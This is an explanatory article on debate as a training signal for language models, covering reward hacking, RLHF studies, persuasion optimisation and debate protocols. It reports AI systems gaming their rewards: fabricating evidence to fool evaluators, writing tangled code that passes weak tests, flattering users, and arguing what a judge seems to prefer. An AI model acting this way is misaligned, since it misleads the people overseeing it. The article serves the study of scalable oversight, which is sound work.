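# Debate as a training signal for hard tasks, and whether it discourages manipulation

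## Why rewarding a judge's approval can teach persuasion

Debate is a way to train language models on questions whose answers are hard to check. One copy of a model answers a question, a second copy attacks the answer, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether the answer stands. Both copies learn from the verdict, which serves as their reward. Researchers proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that an answer that only sounds right would lose once an opponent could point out its flaws.

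Debate training still rewards a model for persuading the judge, but the judge also hears from an opponent. This could help in three ways: judges might reach more accurate verdicts, models trained on those verdicts might give more correct answers, and those models might manipulate less. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a model could become more accurate and still browbeat its judge.

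### Three sources of reward

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, this moves the model towards answers that score highly, regardless of why they do.

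The score can come from people, an AI judge, or an automatic check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs far more scores than people can supply. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes the usual workaround: people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the policy trains against those predictions. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with an AI judge, typically a language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with an answer key or running tests on a computer program.

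A model graded against an answer key has no judge to persuade, but only some tasks have answer keys. Some questions have not been answered yet, and for other tasks an answer key makes no sense. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), call this second kind of task fuzzy and give writing quality and open-ended research as examples. Even coding is partly fuzzy, since a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Human grading is also limited, because the record of an AI agent's work on a single task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

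### How training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge from the previous generation is weaker than the policy it grades, or soon will be, and it will accept some wrong answers. In practice these errors follow patterns, and training reinforces the answers that benefit from them, whereas random errors would only add noise to the reward. For example, a judge that accepts long wrong answers more readily than short ones gives long answers a higher average score, so training produces more long answers.

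People are weak judges in this sense too. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that human labelers preferred summaries made of sentences copied from the source, so the models learned to copy. In the 2020 work on summaries, labelers tended to prefer longer ones, and the models ended up writing to the maximum length. OpenAI also trained models increasingly hard against the reward model, and past a certain point the labelers themselves judged the summaries to be worse.

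This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is usually called judge hacking when a debater exploits a judge's weaknesses, for example with length, emphasis or false claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper with the same title as the blog post, look for a particular sign of judge hacking, where the policy's reward rises while the judge's verdicts become less accurate.

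A little arithmetic shows where the pressure goes. Let *p* be the share of questions that the policy answers correctly, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The policy's average reward is then

R = p · a + (1 − p) · f

Training can raise R by raising *p*, which means getting better at the task, or by raising *f*, which means getting better at passing off mistakes. (It can also raise *a* by making correct answers easier to recognise, which is not a problem.) A small increase in *p* raises R in proportion to *a* − *f*, and a small increase in *f* raises it in proportion to 1 − *p*. When *a* is 0.9, *f* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5, equal small increases in *p* and *f* raise R by the same amount. If *f* then climbs to 0.65, a small increase in *p* raises R only half as much as an equal increase in *f*. The incentive to fool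 the judge is therefore largest on hard questions, where the policy is usually wrong, and getting better at fooling the judge reduces the extra reward for being right.

Developers can lower *f* with a better judge, such as one that reasons before it scores. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. In their runs on mathematics, every policy trained with only a judge learned to hack it.

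### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading a judge is not bad in itself, but an answer can do it without giving the judge anything to check. Suppose a judge has a 200-page audit and wants to know whether a company's cash reserves fell in 2019. One answer reads: "Yes. Page 41 lists 8.2 million at the end of 2018 and 6.9 million at the end of 2019." Another reads: "Yes, beyond serious doubt. Any experienced analyst will recognise a business draining its reserves." Both may be right, and either may persuade. But the judge can look up the figures in the first answer, and page 41 would show if the reserves had risen instead. The second answer would sound just as good if "yes" were changed to "no" and "draining" to "building".

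This suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the methods that won the judge's approval would work equally well for a false claim. Checkable evidence works less well for false claims, so persuading the judge with it does not count as manipulation. A manipulative answer can still be correct, as the second answer above may well be, which is one reason to measure correctness and manipulation separately.

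Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each handles some cases poorly. For example, if manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because they are obvious to the target. For AI systems, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

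Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart in a transcript than in theory. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that many real exchanges mix the two. For example, an invented page reference to an audit looks like evidence, but it manipulates a judge who never opens the audit. How much a debater gains from manipulation therefore depends on what the judge can check, and a judge of hard tasks can often check very little in the time available.

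### A test with hurried human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to fool people without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs.

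The main training runs did not use the known answers. For reading, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgments of arguments on this same task and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program.

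| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely moved. The outputs had become harder to judge. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the tests evaluators thought to run. Evaluators were not making less effort, since on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers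 instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often when wrong.

The study became a standard citation for the danger of RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a problem in its code. The training runs had cut the reading passages so short that some 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the passage. In the terms used above, training could hardly change *p*, so it could raise little other than *f*. They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer policy that could take in the whole story, giving the story to the reward model as well, and letting the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the truncation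 but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to not much better than guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's side that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates a person with no time to check a long source. The reply has some merit, because on a hard task the policy often cannot find the answer and the judge cannot verify it. But cutting off the story is a crude way to create that condition, and the percentages in the table are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The study still supports the narrower finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training.

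The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learned from user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a likely case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The model began flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main reward, which had limited such behaviour. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

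### Training for persuasion itself

Wen's models were meant to give correct answers, and persuasion was a side effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made persuasion the goal and measured how accurate the models' claims were. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with one of 19 language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers also extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and used a model with web search to rate their accuracy. On a sample of claims, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

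One experiment used a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn the system drew at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method, called best-of-N sampling, is a substitute for reinforcement learning that leaves the talking model's weights unchanged. On open models it raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate past persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no reliable gain in persuasion. The largest contrast was between two releases of GPT-4o. The later release was 3.50 points more persuasive and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower, though OpenAI had changed its training in ways outsiders could not see.

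The data suggest that false claims are not themselves what persuades people. The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion, and once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for it, inaccurate claims showed no added benefit. An explicit instruction to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims under a reward that did not penalize errors.

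Actual reinforcement learning produced a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The trained model played the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, with a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the rise in an AI juror's belief in conviction over three turns, plus a small term for correct formatting. Against a juror who started out sceptical, 100 training steps raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average gain in belief from 0.49 to 0.86, and its fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. Logical appeals were also associated with larger gains, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Not all of the fabrication was deliberate deceit, because trained models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications as false. The same AI model played the juror and counted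 the fabrications, so the exact totals deserve some caution. The trials also had no defence counsel to answer the prosecutor.

Debate training adds an opponent, which training on a judge's approval alone lacks. One copy of the policy, the proposer, answers a question, and another copy, the critic, argues to the judge that the answer is wrong. After reading both sides, the judge gives a verdict. The proposer earns the reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns it if the judge rejects the answer. Both roles learn from the result, but after deployment developers keep only the proposer's first answer.

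## Why adding an opponent should favour correct answers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed debate in a more symmetrical form, in which both debaters state an answer (possibly the same one). They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains whatever the other loses. A debater that doesn't challenge its opponent's false statement therefore gives up a chance to win.

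The argument rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies to the judge will usually lose to a competent opponent, so each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that every Nash equilibrium of the debate game would be honest, and that self-play, in which copies of one model train against each other, would get close to one. They treated the premise as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

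"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, so the debate has to continue until one side has no effective reply. It can still be short, because the debaters follow the single line of argument they expect to decide the matter instead of listing everything relevant about Alaska and Bali.

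### How a debate narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one powerful model gives it a solution to check, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found, as with a completed sudoku. With two debaters that play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

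A model on its own can show the judge a solution, but to show that no objection defeats a claim, it might have to go through exponentially many objections. An opponent trained to win will choose the best objection, so the judge only has to look at that one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, the proposer splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and the critic says which count is false.

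| Disputed range | Proposer's claim | Proposer's counts for the halves | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the claim above it, then divides 15 by 3 and rules for the critic. The proposer could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but whenever a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. If the proposer had given the correct count of six, it could have answered every challenge truthfully, and the critic could not have won. Because each round halves the range, a dispute about the primes below a trillion would take about 40 rounds and end with a single number to test.

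The judge's share of the work is small even by stricter measures. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very few are enough. But the debaters can need an enormous amount of computation, as in the prime example, where the critic must know which half of a large range contains the false count. Irving and colleagues therefore called their complexity results analogies, and did not expect practical models to solve everything in PSPACE.

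### A debate about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not yet hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They first trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, two players saw the whole image. The honest player named the true digit and the liar named a different one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which chose between the two digits. The players could not misreport a pixel, but each could choose the pixels that helped its case. The judge now picked the true digit 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

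Part of that rise may come from an easier task, because the judge now chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any of the nine wrong ones. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still well above the results for random pixels. Making the liar commit to one digit evidently helped the judge a lot. Most successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

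The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and they explored 10,000 continuations before each move. They learned nothing from one game to the next. The experiment suggests that honesty has an advantage when both sides play well, at least if the players cannot fake evidence, but it leaves open whether a model in training would discover that advantage.

### When criticism makes correctness pay

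In a hypothetical case, a proposer can give either a right answer to a hard question or a more polished wrong one. Without a critic, the judge accepts the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time, so training favours the wrong answer.

If we now add a critic that looks for real errors, it exposes those in the wrong answer, and the judge's acceptance rate for that answer falls to 30%. The critic can find only quibbles in the right answer, whose acceptance rate falls to 60%. The right answer now earns twice as much reward on average as the wrong one.

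Suppose instead that the critic bluffs, claiming that the answer contains an elementary mistake whether or not it does, and the judge half believes it. Both of the original rates halve, from 80% to 40% for the wrong answer and from 70% to 35% for the right one.

| | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| Critic finds real errors | 60% | 30% | +30 points |
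| Critic bluffs | 35% | 40% | −5 points |

The wrong answer still pays, even though the proposer now loses most of its debates. Critiques must hurt wrong answers more than right ones, and by enough to cancel any head start the wrong ones have. If criticism lowers the acceptance rates *a* (for right answers) and *f* (for wrong ones) by Δa and Δf, correctness pays when

Δf − Δa > f − a

The bluff lowered the wrong answer's score by 40 points and the right answer's by 35, so the wrong answer's lead only shrank from 10 points to 5. A drop in the proposer's win rate is therefore poor evidence that the critic is helping.

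The critic may also gain by bluffing. In this example, bluffing against the right answer raises its chance of winning from 40% to 65%. The debaters in the 2018 game could defend the same answer, so nobody had to lie, which Irving and colleagues counted as an advantage. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer cannot do this, so when the answer is right, it can win only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in one of their training runs, the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge.

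### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

An honest and skilful critic can also have difficulty. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous claim and later choosing whichever meaning suited the debater. Their remedy for AI debaters, called cross-examination, was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the claim and let the opponent question that copy, which would not know what was said later.

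"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" offers no remedy for the problem it describes. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater denies this, claiming first that there is no prime factor below some number X, and second that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably say which, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number, and no known method can do that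 in a feasible time. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge picks a step to check, the honest argument will always pass, but the dishonest one will almost always pass too.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work, since a judge might see that an error in a short proof should be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The physics arguments contained no such clue. Two honest arguments had reached around 30 claims each when less than half of their structure was filled in. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to rule correctly on the small claims at the bottom.

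Such arguments are also easy to make. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends that claim the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

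An honest critic can reply only that there is an error somewhere and that any given step is unlikely to contain it. A bluffing critic could say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge then cannot lower *f* without also lowering *a*, as in the last row of the table above. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only arguments short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contained many flaws. In complexity terms, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the range of trustworthy conclusions shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge that can make random checks, and most of the theoretical gain from having an opponent disappears.

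### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to ban unfinished arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that in the simplest case work like this:

1. The proposer writes out every step of the reasoning behind its answer.
2. The critic reads all of it and points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else, and the result decides the debate.

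The critic can find an error by checking the argument one step at a time. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, a debater would have to write out a check of every candidate, and there are far too many. "Doubly efficient" means that the work stays manageable for both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

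People often disagree about individual steps, so a more elaborate version has the proposer give probabilities. Suppose a proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. The proposer must state how likely a human is to find a clear methodological flaw in that study, say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

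This version needs a limit, called a Lipschitz condition, on how sensitive the conclusion is to human judgments, since many tiny errors could otherwise add up to a different answer. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of the sensitivity. The debaters must also predict human judgments accurately, because they cannot ask a person about every step. The theory does not cover judges who are consistently wrong about some questions, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list as an open problem.

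The most demanding requirement is a complete argument that someone can write out at a feasible length, in steps that a patient human could check. An expert whose confidence comes from years of experience may have no such argument, and the same may be true of a model that has learned useful shortcuts from its training data.

### Estimating where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to debates that zoom in on one part of an argument, and gave the critic an easier job. Instead of finding the error, it estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They call the proposer the prover and this kind of critic the estimator. The game proceeds as follows:

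1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question down into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a human can judge directly.

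The prover gets a small initial reward if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate. Later rewards depend on whether the estimator is consistent. The estimator's probabilities for a set of subclaims imply a probability for the claim above them, which may differ from the one it gave earlier. If the prover predicted the direction of the difference, it gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If it predicted the wrong direction, the prover loses and the estimator gains. In the last round, the human judgment replaces the implied probability. The stakes rise each round so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's error is finally exposed.

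Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can identify which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to bet on one but will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about 1 point. In an obfuscated argument, the prover has no information that the estimator lacks, so it can't earn a substantial reward.

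An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, and all ten are. The estimator can assign the conclusion a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, as if exactly one unidentified subclaim were false. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim.

To prevent this, the protocol requires a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. For the chain of ten, ρ is 10. When two thirds of studies find a drug effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most do, so ρ is only 4 however many studies there are.

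The honest prover needs a stable argument and must know the right answer to every subclaim in it. If it has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of mistake. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to a computer proof checker, because every step of a proof has to hold, which makes proofs a poor fit for the protocol. It is not known how many practical questions have stable arguments.

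There are further limits. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. With ten, the relevant factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs the estimator's strategy with a procedure that consults the true answers. It establishes that a good strategy exists, but trainers who lack the answers cannot use that procedure to find it. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a new definition of stability corrected.)

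Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler game for the same kinds of problem. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support some claim, when in truth most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be false examples, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single false example would remove the majority, so the critic can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

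Honest play is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas the 2025 guarantee relies on an estimator that adapts to a particular prover. The result also holds for each question separately. But the chance of catching a lie falls with every level of the debate, to as little as 1 in 64 after three levels when ρ is 4, so the debate may have to run many times. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. For debates of this kind, sensitivity to small errors seems to be a barrier that better rules alone won't remove.

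### From equilibrium to what models learn

A game can have an honest equilibrium that training never reaches. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any. A debater that started lying again would then win for a while. They also acknowledged that training a powerful AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They thought rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would not help, because the two could collude on a consistent lie.

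*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how debaters learn when they do not know in advance how the judge decides. In one of the paper's constructed games, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and an argument that the critic could refute. If the critic makes a useless reply, the proposer wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the wrong answer in every later round.

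The critic may have no reason to improve either. Every critic loses to a right answer with a sound argument, so all strategies have the same worst case, and a critic that only minimises its worst-case losses gains nothing by choosing one over another. Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. The proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. In another of their games, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with this correction, while two debaters that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. The researchers designed these games to be difficult, so the numbers don't predict how often language models will be wrong. But the results show that training debaters to win does not guarantee in general that they will end up being right.

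In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of the prover-estimator game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and began each debate with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and judged the final subclaims by majority vote over repeated checks.

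Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each claim. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. Every fifth round they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear progress, with rewards close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were near 50%.

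Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies, in which the players exploit the estimator's weaknesses or make moves that convey no information. They attribute it to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to scale. Their evidence for this is thin, because the prover was updated only once every five rounds. That allowed at most 20 updates in a 100-round run, so the prover barely changed and can hardly have learned to exploit anything. The theory also assumes a prover that can break a claim into sensible parts, which these models often could not do. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they did not measure obfuscation.

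Guan and Hou also say that the results do not refute the theory. The experiment does show that sound incentives do little for players too weak to produce a meaningful game, because the rewards are then mostly noise. Larger experiments are needed to test whether models that already argue competently would learn to play honestly. For those experiments, Guan and Hou recommend first checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator on its own, and only then letting the two players learn against each other.

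## Setting up the debate and computing the reward

The prover-estimator game is complicated, and Guan and Hou's small models never learned to play it well. Recent training runs with larger models use a simpler game, in which the proposer answers, the critic replies and the judge votes. Its designers must still decide who picks the answers, whether the critic may agree, who speaks last and how much the judge sees. Each choice changes how a debater can win, and therefore what it learns.

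### Assigned sides or a free answer

In many earlier experiments, researchers assigned each debater a side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, with one debater told to defend each answer. Only the debaters could read the story, so they supported their claims with quotations, which a tool checked against the text. The debate ran for three rounds, and each argument was limited to 150 words because AI judges tended to favour longer arguments.

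Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes the judge easy to score, since exactly one debater always defends the right answer. But the other debater must always defend a wrong one, and someone has to supply the possible answers in advance, which nobody can do for an unsolved problem. Training also rewards the model for defending wrong answers well, because it is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and the model never practises finding an answer of its own.

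*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open debate with open consultancy. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent argues the other side. In open consultancy, a single model argues for its own choice and the judge can question it. Judges in open consultancy believed the model about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Judges in open debate did slightly worse when the debater had chosen correctly, but were much better at spotting a wrong choice. The study didn't train models on these verdicts, but using the debate verdicts as rewards would have reinforced fewer mistakes than using the consultancy verdicts.

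A debater that is free to choose its side may not argue for what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. They asked four language models 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. They then described the judge to a debater as someone likely to hold the opposite view, and let the debater pick a side. The models often argued for the side the judge seemed to prefer instead of their own. Without the description, they rarely argued against their own view.

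Debaters won more often when they argued for their own view. This fits the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it also shows a weakness of assigning sides. A debater who believes the wrong answer may defend it better than an opponent who was assigned the right answer but doesn't believe it.

A second result fits this reading less well. Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against the debater's own view. GPT-5 rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one does not believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. This can happen in people, but they are unsure whether it also happens in language models.

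The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation for the difference in wins. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its opinions probably decided many debates. If it shared the debaters' moral views, they would win more often when defending those views, even without arguing better. On either explanation, a judge that rewards well-made arguments could end up rewarding insincere ones.

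### One proposal or two

Two debaters that each pick their own answer often pick the same one. In a 2026 experiment, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5-mini solve programming tasks, and both solutions were correct 82% of the time. On harder visual puzzles, both were correct 44% of the time. When the solutions agree, the debaters have nothing important to dispute, so they either say so or argue about trivial details.

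When both proposed solutions are wrong, a debate between them can also mislead the judge by implying that one deserves to win. Elasky and Nakasako compared these debates with a version in which the two proposers defended their solutions without responding to each other. Debate made the judge's verdicts significantly less accurate in six of eight comparisons and made no clear difference in the other two. They attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to judges accepting plausible arguments when both solutions were wrong.

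Comparison can help a judge, because it is often easier to say which of two essays is better than whether one is good, and a correct solution can help the judge notice what is wrong with another. In their 2026 experiments on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions with no critic, and gave a reward of 1 to the solution it preferred and 0 to the other. The policy learned to hack the judge faster than it did when the judge scored solutions one at a time. This scheme also gives one solution the full reward even when both are wrong.

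Recent work has therefore moved towards a format in which a single proposer chooses which answer to defend and a critic responds. The critic always has a specific answer to examine, and the format also works for open questions because nobody has to list the options first.

### Whether the critic may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose its side. The critic reads the answer, declares whether it agrees, and argues for that verdict. The debaters can both win or both lose. The critic's agreement is therefore informative to the judge, and neither debater has to argue for a falsehood.

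*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) credits Kenton with the idea of making the critic's objection optional, as a way to compare debate fairly with open consultancy. If the critic had to object, it would have to argue for a falsehood whenever the answer was right. The consultant never has to do this, so requiring an objection would put debate at a disadvantage.

For training, however, Kenton and colleagues used a critic that is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer. In their blog post, they compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case regardless of guilt or innocence. The rules allow the critic to lie. The aim is to make the proposer write answers that survive the harshest criticism available. If the critic could also be rewarded for agreeing, it would have less reason to search for hidden errors, and both debaters could be rewarded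 for endorsing the same convincing mistake. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training with a lone judge.

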